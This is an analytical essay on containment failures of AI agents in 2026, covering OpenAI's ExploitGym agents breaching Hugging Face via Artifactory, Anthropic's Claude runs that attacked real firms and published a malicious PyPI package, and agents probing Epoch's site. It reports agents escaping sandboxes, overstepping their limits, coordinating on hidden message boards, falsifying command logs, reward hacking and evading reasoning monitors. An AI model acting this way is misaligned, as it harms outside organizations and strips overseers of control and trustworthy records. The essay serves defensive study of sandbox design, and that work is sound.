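A study that the AI Security Institute published in August 2026 left agents' internet access on and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8% of runs, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%. Because the agents had no outer barrier to defeat, this figure measures how often they misused access they already had, not how often a sandbox fails. It does help to estimate how often a barrier would have something to stop.

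### Why a passed test goes out of date

The result of a sandbox test depends on the attacker, so it can become outdated as models improve. A container that withstood Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 may not withstand Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared less than five months later. Even the same model may succeed with a larger budget.

A sandbox can also become weaker while its code stays the same. On April 7, 2026, Firecracker's developers released a fix for a flaw that could help an attacker escape from a VM. Attackers could learn from the fix that older versions had the flaw. More than six weeks later, self-hosted copies of e2b with the default settings still ran an older version of Firecracker. A test that e2b passed in March would not have covered an attacker who knew about the flaw, or Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on the same day as the fix.

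## Containment failures at AI laboratories in 2026

In 2026, AI companies reported several cases in which models had left a test environment and reached real computers on the internet. In the largest and best documented case, agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, in July. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August, with a timeline that starts in April.

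### The environment OpenAI intended

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove that the attack works. As is common in capability tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, so it depended mainly on the test environment to prevent harm.

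Each run had its own container with tools such as a shell and Python, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. The agents had no direct internet connection. They installed packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers as an internal mirror of public registries, much like the one in the coding-agent example. OpenAI says the controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

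### Warnings from April to early July

The earliest known misuse of Artifactory came during training, before the hacking tests. Agents first wrote a stray file to it on April 20. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After a long search for alternatives, the agent tried and failed to get outside material through Artifactory.

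On May 12, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. Agents in other runs found such notes the next day and added their own, using the storage as an improvised message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login credential that also let them write to the service, so they did not need to exploit a security flaw.

By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly using information from the board. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any action in response.

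On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognized that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic overloaded Artifactory late on July 4. Staff investigating the outage found the unauthorized administrator access. On July 5 and 6, they rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the requests agents could make. The leaders of the response still did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it on June 27. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on July 7.

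### The intrusion

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached an outside website through Artifactory, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Later that day they set up a new message board by leaving text in the storage through a method the fixes had not blocked.

On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the VM around their containers. One of them tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a permitted service that led outside, so the network block did little to contain it.

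The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and shared them on the board. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems together. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines managed together. They went from controlling one worker to having high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

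OpenAI did not detect the intrusion while it was happening. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own research systems.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and had taken over a machine running Artifactory. On July 20, OpenAI found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face, which connected the two investigations.

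### Four kinds of failure

The most important failure was that OpenAI blocked the containers from the internet but let them use Artifactory, a service that could reach it. By Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to either trust Artifactory or confine it too. Artifactory had too many flaws to be trusted, and its connections were too open for it to count as confined. The July fixes closed specific holes in Artifactory but left it connected to the outside, so the next flaw gave agents a new way out.

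The shared credential made matters worse by letting agents in unrelated runs write to the same storage, and on June 26 it gave them the starting point for administrator access. When many runs use one login, staff also find it harder to tell which run made a request, and they can't cancel one agent's access without affecting the rest.

Artifactory's writable storage connected runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and it retained material after those runs ended. On July 19, agents from a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting a container after each run gives little protection if a service outside the container keeps what the agent wrote.

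The storage could also carry an attack from one sandbox to another. In July, agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the replacement.

The last kind of failure was detecting a problem without stopping it. On June 27, the monitoring tool worked and staff correctly identified what the agents were doing, but they let the run continue. The alert that ended the tests came 22 days later. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

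The first three failures all involved Artifactory, so an analyst counting independent layers should have treated the controls that relied on it as one.

### The redesign and the September incident

OpenAI's new design assumes that an agent may take over any single run, service or machine. Its main parts answer different failures:

| Change | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| VM-based sandboxes for all high-risk model code | Agents took over the systems around their containers |
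| Independent network limits on the sandbox and on the wider cluster | One route around the network controls was enough to reach the internet |
| Isolation, restriction or replacement of supporting services | Agents used Artifactory to reach the internet and each other |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, with tools to halt whole classes of runs | Staff let the run continue after the June alert |

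The change to supporting services matters most, because the agents reached Hugging Face through one of these services. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment. High-risk runs are no longer allowed internet access, directly or through another service, apart from a controlled cache of web content when a task needs it. Stronger VMs alone would probably not have prevented the intrusion. The agent that controlled its VM on July 9 still needed Artifactory to get out, and OpenAI reports no case in which an agent broke through a hypervisor.

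The two network layers will help only if they are independent. OpenAI says technical controls will stop sandboxes and compromised services from changing their own network limits. These controls are a response to an incident on July 19, when agents used stolen credentials to create new public entry points into part of OpenAI's infrastructure. But OpenAI has not published enough detail to show whether one set of administrator credentials could still change both layers.

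OpenAI removed the shared credential in July, but its August plan includes no specific rule about giving each run its own credentials.

In June, the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Under the new shutdown rules, staff who receive an urgent alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to people's decisions. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for.

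Some safeguards from OpenAI's products might also be usable in tests. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software used with Codex reduced the rate at which models attacked out-of-scope infrastructure more than 100-fold. An instruction to stay within the assigned target could be compatible with ExploitGym, whereas filters on hacking would defeat its purpose.

Another control failed on September 20. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents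 probed US government websites.

### METR's investigation

The main outside check on OpenAI's account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI, where they examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

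The investigators confirmed much of the sequence but differed from OpenAI on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had calculated the secret flags within hours, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Keeping the answers out of reach would not have removed their reason for attacking Hugging Face.

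The two accounts also appear to conflict over the agents' logs. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its sample, in which agents had falsified the record of a command. These falsifications were small trials, and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. But the agents carried them out by leaving their containers and replacing part of the system that ran their commands. This is a good reason to keep that system and its records out of the agents' reach.

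METR also found that a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. It could not establish why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The attack had already slowed by July 13, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. There is no evidence that one of OpenAI's barriers ended the attack, and nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone.

METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned fixes, so most of the layer-by-layer account relies on information from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says any removals important to the conclusions are explicitly noted. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They found that it made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of events.

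### Breaches in other companies' tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organizations. The runs took place in an environment provided by Irregular, an outside testing company. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had an open internet connection, while the prompt told Claude that it had none.

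In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. The model recognized that the company was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

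These models reached the internet without having to defeat a barrier. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test starts. It also asks them to check that each task has a solution, since agents often look elsewhere when there is none, and to monitor runs so they can stop any that go out of bounds.

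In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. After a fuller assessment, it placed more of the blame on the models, concluding that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

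Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is consistent with its criticism of the models, because the attacks required both the open connection and the models' behavior.

The assessment also found that new monitors Anthropic tested, which review a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Claude Code's command reviewer avoids this problem because it isn't given the agent's explanations. OpenAI's new monitors may have the same weakness because they examine models' reasoning, although they also examine actions. Anthropic found that its separate live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior.

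A test with a Google model went wrong in October, although Google did not run it. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a BleepingComputer report, describes how Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organization Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

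On October 20, about 40 of these agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and private test records. The researchers later moved the experiment to a local copy of the site. Some agents recognized the copy, found the real server's address and connected to it. When the researchers blocked direct access, the agents tried other network routes and outside services. The local copy could work as a decoy only while the agents believed it was the real site or had no other connection.

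### Badly built boxes, or boxes built for a weaker occupant

One explanation for these incidents is poor engineering. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an article by a manager at the security company Forescout, compares them to a firewall with an overlooked connection around it. Security teams have dealt with such mistakes for decades. The open connection in Anthropic's tests, the shared login at OpenAI and the decision to continue after an alert all fit this explanation. A package store filled in advance, with no outside connection of its own, would have closed OpenAI's main route however capable the agents were, but it would also have prevented them from installing anything OpenAI had not anticipated.

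The other explanation is that OpenAI designed its environment for less capable models. Its agents found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, and hundreds of them worked together on the attack. When staff closed one route, the agents found another. They regained internet access about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's sample began. OpenAI had expected agents to use Artifactory to install packages and had not prepared for a coordinated attack on it.

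The computer scientist Stuart Russell emphasizes the loss of control more. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He warns that similar events could happen in financial markets.

Poor engineering is enough to explain how the models in Anthropic's incidents reached the internet. They had an open connection, and their later attacks used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Poor engineering and the agents' capability both help explain OpenAI's case. Its design contained familiar mistakes, but less capable agents might not have found the flaws or exploited them so quickly.

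The explanations lead to different remedies. A badly built sandbox needs a thorough inspection and repair, while one built for a weaker model needs a new inspection whenever the model improves, even if nobody made a mistake the first time. Both companies have adopted the second, more demanding approach by using their own models to look for weaknesses in their sandboxes, and OpenAI plans to make this testing continuous.

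### What case reports leave out

Companies seldom report the attempts that a sandbox blocks, so the number of published failures can't show how often sandboxes work. Anthropic's first review found six damaging runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This isn't a sandbox failure rate, because the damaging runs had an open connection and the review did not establish how many of the others did.

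The search also missed a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August, along with other runs that had internet access, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Perhaps few companies have searched their records this thoroughly. Victims can't be relied on to report the attacks, since the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

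Anthropic reported finding no case, in recent internal tests with its own sandbox tools, of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models did exploit various configuration mistakes, but they did not compromise any system outside the sandbox. Anthropic did not say how many runs it conducted or how often models tried to escape, so a success rate can't be calculated.

After the first two companies disclosed containment failures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Later cases make it less likely that the problem is isolated, but they don't show how common such failures are. Companies may differ in how hard they look for failures and how much they disclose, so a company with more reported incidents doesn't necessarily have weaker sandboxes.

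Outside investigators need extensive access to explain a single case. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to have permission to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI, METR's team read transcripts and spoke to researchers, but it could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

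Reports of near misses would help, but they need to show whether a barrier was tested. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. Hindustan Times reported that the agent never ran the scripts, so the case does not show whether the sandbox would have stopped them.

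## When the hazard grows or adapts

OpenAI had built its test environment for the threat as it understood it, but by July 2026 its agents posed a greater threat than that. Structural engineers rarely have this problem, because although a winter may bring more snow than a roof's designer expected, building a stronger roof doesn't make the snow heavier.

The demands on a sandbox can increase in five ways. A newer model may be more capable, or the same model may put in more effort. Being blocked may lead an agent to look for other routes. Training may reward the agent for finding them, and agents may share what they find with other agents.

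### Growth from one model to the next

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures each model's hacking ability by the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

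Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Its later update, *More compute, more capability*, reports that for models released over the previous year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task. AISI (2026) had listed no newer estimate of the doubling time on its blog by late November, but it did report that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A company that runs open models in its sandboxes therefore has to contain about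 the same hacking ability as one that runs closed models, only a few months later.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a sandbox can withstand m times the load that today's best model puts on it, and that the load doubles every D months. After t months the load has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D), and the margin runs out when that factor reaches m. The time until then is:

T = D log₂ m

With a fourfold margin and a load that doubles every 4.7 months, T is 4.7 × 2 = 9.4 months. The table gives the lifetime in months of other margins. Its last row assumes growth 60% faster than a 4.7-month doubling, as it might be for agents with large budgets.

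| Doubling time | Twofold margin | Fourfold margin | Tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 | 16 | 26.6 |
| 5.7 months | 5.7 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| 4.7 months | 4.7 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| 2.9 months | 2.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 |

Doubling a sandbox's safety factor keeps it adequate for only one more doubling time. A safety factor of 2, like that of Hansson's bridge, would last 4.7 months, the doubling time in AISI's February estimate. At that rate, a sandbox meant to go three years without changes would need a safety factor of about 200.

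The formula assumes that the hazard grows smoothly, but it can jump when a company replaces one model with another. Even a new version of the same model can increase it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated company networks, including one that no model had completed before.

### Why task length is only a stand-in for load

Nobody has measured a sandbox's strength in hours of expert work, so m is hard to estimate for a real product. The growth rate is uncertain too. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. The tasks cover only some of the skills an attacker needs, and the simulated networks have no active defenders. AI models also struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

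Doubling task length may not double the load either. If the load grew only with the square root of task length, it would take twice as long to double, and the fourfold margin would last 18.8 months. Nobody knows the true relationship, and it probably differs between barriers. An allowlist with a wrong entry may have had no margin from the start, because an agent might need only five minutes to exploit the error.

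The 80% success rate is also poorly suited to judging escape risk, because it describes a model that can do a job dependably, whereas an escape has to succeed only once. If a model had a 1% chance of escaping in each run and the runs were independent, 300 runs would give it a 95% chance of at least one escape. An operator who starts more runs therefore raises the chance of an escape, even if the model stays the same.

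### Effort

AISI found that the longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs to complete it. Agents with small token budgets therefore fail on the longest tasks first, and a low score may mean only that the budget ran out. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks they could complete from roughly 2 hours to 14. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that sevenfold rise equals about 13 months of progress. Raising the budget this way would be enough to exceed a fourfold margin based on the smaller budget.

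More reasoning effort also affects what agents try to do. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than those in its products. It found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the improvised message board. The longer the agents worked, the more often they used methods they weren't permitted to use.

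Running longer would have some effect by itself, because it gives an agent more chances to try a forbidden route. OpenAI's comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of more thorough reasoning.

A company can limit a model's effort by capping the tokens or steps it uses. For the coding agent that needs packages, a modest cap would probably do little harm, since a repair that takes far longer than expected deserves a person's attention anyway. In capability tests, a cap hides part of what the tester wants to measure. Testers who avoid caps for this reason need stronger sandboxes than the same model would need in everyday use.

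### Blocked routes and impossible tasks

A sandbox can increase the pressure it has to withstand when the agent inside has been told to finish a task and can't. A dam does the same, because the water it holds back gets deeper and pushes harder, so engineers build spillways to let the excess out safely.

The clearest figures come from ExploitGym, the hacking test in OpenAI's incident. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

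These figures show that agents stuck on hard tasks looked for help, but the difficulty came from the tasks, not the sandbox. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, so the effects of difficulty and effort are hard to separate. OpenAI's training records give more direct evidence about barriers. Its models probed their surroundings especially often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. One agent had to set a particular time for a post on a local website, but the site had no function for this. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly.

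OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Giving models a permitted way to stop could relieve much of the pressure behind the July attack. It could also teach them to give up on hard tasks they could have solved, which would make capability tests less informative. OpenAI could remove the unsolved tasks instead, but some of them may be solvable, and those would reveal the next advance.

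### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model that gets around a barrier and scores well becomes more likely to try again. OpenAI found this in the records of the model mainly responsible for the attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the hidden original into its answer and received a high reward.

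A simplified calculation shows how fast such a habit could spread. Suppose each round of training strengthens behaviors in proportion to their reward, a shortcut always succeeds, and honest work succeeds half the time. The odds of choosing the shortcut then double every round. A model that starts by choosing it one time in 1,000 would choose it more than half the time after ten rounds. If the task has no honest solution, only the shortcut can earn a reward.

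OpenAI reports that probing outside permitted bounds increased over part of one training run that contributed to the model. The rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same during a run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI counted these cases with monitors it had improved after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The increase could also partly reflect growing skill, since a more capable model will find more openings even if it is no more inclined to look for them.

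Training can make the hazard itself grow by teaching a model to exploit flaws in its environment. The model keeps this habit when it moves to a different sandbox, and patching the original flaw doesn't remove it. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but a model may still have learned to look for others.

### Agents that recruit other agents

OpenAI's agents passed access and methods between separate runs through shared storage. Agents can also share information in places the company doesn't own. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes an OpenAI model that used a wiki page as a message board for agents.

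Agents also passed goals to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face because its task didn't cover outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorization. Other agents refused to take part. Some objected to particular tactics, such as emailing the owner of a dataset, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

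A hazard that spreads needs a different calculation from one that only has to get through a barrier. Nuclear engineers use the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it grows. When k is below 1, a single fission leads to this many in total, including itself:

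1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

A k of 0.5 gives a total of 2, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. A small change in k can therefore affect the total far more when k is near 1.

For agents, k could be the number of others that read a harmful message multiplied by the share that act on it and pass it on. If 40 agents read each message and half of them pass it on, k is 20. A filter that blocks 90% of messages leaves k at 2, so the number of affected agents still doubles every round, even though the same filter would be a good absorber against a fixed hazard. Blocking 96% lowers k to 0.8, and the outbreak ends after about five agents on average.

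Reactor designers lower k by adding materials that absorb neutrons and, in fuel stores, by spacing the fuel so that fewer neutrons cross between pieces. Sandbox designers can do the equivalent by cutting the connections between sandboxes. If each run has its own package cache and no other shared channel, k is zero even if every agent would obey every message it read. A filter, or training that teaches agents to distrust unfamiliar senders, by contrast, has to keep working as messages become more persuasive.

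The average can mislead when one service connects many agents. A message in a store that 1,200 agents read can affect hundreds at once, even if most messages reach nobody. Stored messages also remain available to later runs, so the number of readers grows until someone clears the store. Unlike neutrons, which behave the same way each time, agents may also become better at recruiting others.

### Matthew Green's argument about worms

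A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) considers whether agents in separate sandboxes could spread something similar. Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who says he mostly referees other people's arguments about AI safety.

In a passage that Willison quotes, Green says a worm of this kind needs a message that takes over an agent and an agent that will pass the message to the next agent. He finds both in OpenAI's incident, where agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache and the instructions changed what the recipients did. He then imagines the same situation with separately deployed personal assistants instead of separate training runs, and with email, Slack or shared documents instead of the cache. He thinks those assistants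 would have everything a worm needs.

If he is right, a stronger sandbox around each agent would not be enough. An assistant that handles email has to read strangers' messages and send its own. It could pass on a malicious instruction using the access its owner gave it, and the sandbox, like an allowlist, would still be working as designed.

Green notes that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that tell a model to copy them, but that nobody has yet seen one in the wild. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a related threat, a worm that uses AI to plan a different attack for each machine it reaches. Patching a single flaw, which can stop an ordinary worm, would not stop this kind because it can look for another flaw.

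The argument is weakest where it moves from OpenAI's agents to personal assistants. OpenAI's agents mostly ran on the same model, had similar tasks and gained something from sharing their discoveries. Assistants from different companies would have less in common and less reason to cooperate, and their makers would probably have switched on safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. These differences should lower k, but nobody has measured k for assistants in ordinary use. With millions of assistants exchanging messages, even a small share of obedient ones might be enough.

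Another possible defense is to slow the spread. A nuclear reactor is controllable because some of its neutrons, less than 1%, emerge some time after fission, which slows the reaction enough for operators to adjust it. A company could similarly delay automatic forwarding, or hold new files in a shared cache for a day before other agents can read them. A delay doesn't lower k, but it gives people time to respond.

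### Removing the hazard

Every barrier described so far is meant to hold something dangerous inside. In the 1970s the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for having less of it in the first place, an idea he summed up as "what you don't have, can't leak". In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant held a large amount of hot, flammable liquid, partly because each pass through its reactors converted only a little of it into the product. In Kletz's approach, now called inherent safety, designers first ask whether a plant could hold less of a dangerous substance, use a safer one or run under milder conditions, and only then add protective equipment.

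Passwords are the best candidates for this treatment in a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends keeping secrets away from the agent and supplying them by another route. Willison describes a sandbox from the software company Deno that does this with placeholder keys and an outside proxy, much as Airlock does.

No increase in ability lets an agent read a secret that isn't in its sandbox, so the margin formula doesn't apply to that secret. The agent can still misuse the key through the proxy, for example by deleting files at the approved address. Kletz's other questions help limit such misuse. The company could use a read-only key or have the agent work on invented customer records.

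Inherent safety can't remove every hazard. A refinery needs flammable liquids, and an AI agent has to be capable to be useful. In a hacking test, the tester wants to measure the agent's ability to attack software, so the designer can limit what is in the agent's environment but can't reduce that ability.

### Clearing, retesting and stopping

Deleting the contents of a sandbox after each run stops an agent from building on earlier work. NVIDIA recommends this to prevent code and secrets from accumulating. The deletion has to cover every service that keeps data, as the key material left in OpenAI's package store showed. AISI also found that an agent in one of its sandboxes could use small traces to name the institute, infer a staff member's identity and piece together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

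Clearing a system's storage doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. OpenAI's July rebuild of its package service wiped the message board, but agents soon made another. OpenAI notes that the agents' model had been in training while the original board existed, and some of what it learned there probably survived the rebuild. OpenAI later locked away the model's weights and stopped work on it and the models derived from it.

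Regular retesting is the best way to handle growth between models, because a barrier then needs only enough margin to last until the next test and repair. If the hazard doubles every 4.7 months, three months between tests and two months for repairs require a margin of about 2.1. That is far easier to achieve than the margin of 200 needed for three years, but it is enough only if the company tests each new model before relying on the sandbox to hold it. In March 2026, Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that no model had solved the kernel-level scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench. Within months, a newer model escaped in every scenario.

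A retest also needs a realistic budget. AISI is developing a way to check whether a model's results have stopped improving as its budget grows. If they are still improving, they show only a lower limit on what the model can do.

Stopping thresholds are most useful against a hazard that grows during a run. OpenAI plans to set levels of misbehavior at which it will contain a model immediately, correct it during training or correct it before the next run. It has not published the levels. It also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. If the number of agents in an attack doubled every two hours, it would grow by about 19% in 30 minutes. If nobody acted for 12 hours overnight, it would grow to 64 times its original size.

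A mechanism for stopping an agent must also work when other barriers are in place. Willison reports an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's auto mode. In a few runs, the agent noticed that it had started a malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode's reviewer blocked the command. A shutdown control outside the sandbox would not need the reviewer's approval.

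### What an agent can still reach

Some security specialists think the attention to growing capability is misplaced. They argue that an agent, however clever, can use only the privileges and systems within its reach. TechRadar's columnist, whose company sells software for running agents, says the July incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox with separated privileges. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes an open-weight model from 2025 could have done something similar in most networks. He thinks the attack surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better.

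Parts of the incident support them. After a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over one of Hugging Face's machines, it couldn't read the wider system's secrets because the credentials it had stolen lacked permission. Agents also took over a customer's container at the cloud company Modal, which the customer had left open to anyone on the internet, but Modal says its own isolation held. On July 19, agents gained control of an OpenAI machine through a Linux kernel flaw that, Green points out, had been public for weeks.

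An agent's reach includes whatever the software allows by mistake, and a more capable agent can find more of those mistakes. Agents have obtained administrator-level access at Hugging Face by routes nobody had meant to give them. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester whose version of GPT-5.6, specialized in hacking, repeatedly got out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester concluded that such machines expose too much code, including code for features as ordinary as a display. This supports removing unneeded features, but it also means a list of permissions can't fully describe what a capable agent can reach.

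Restricting privileges works best against a more capable model when the sandbox doesn't contain the resource at all. If the coding agent has no keys in its sandbox, no shared storage and only a fixed set of packages, a model that is better at stealing keys or sending messages gains little. It might still find a flaw in the hypervisor. It could also be more skillful at hiding a harmful change in the code it writes, which the company takes out of the sandbox and runs.
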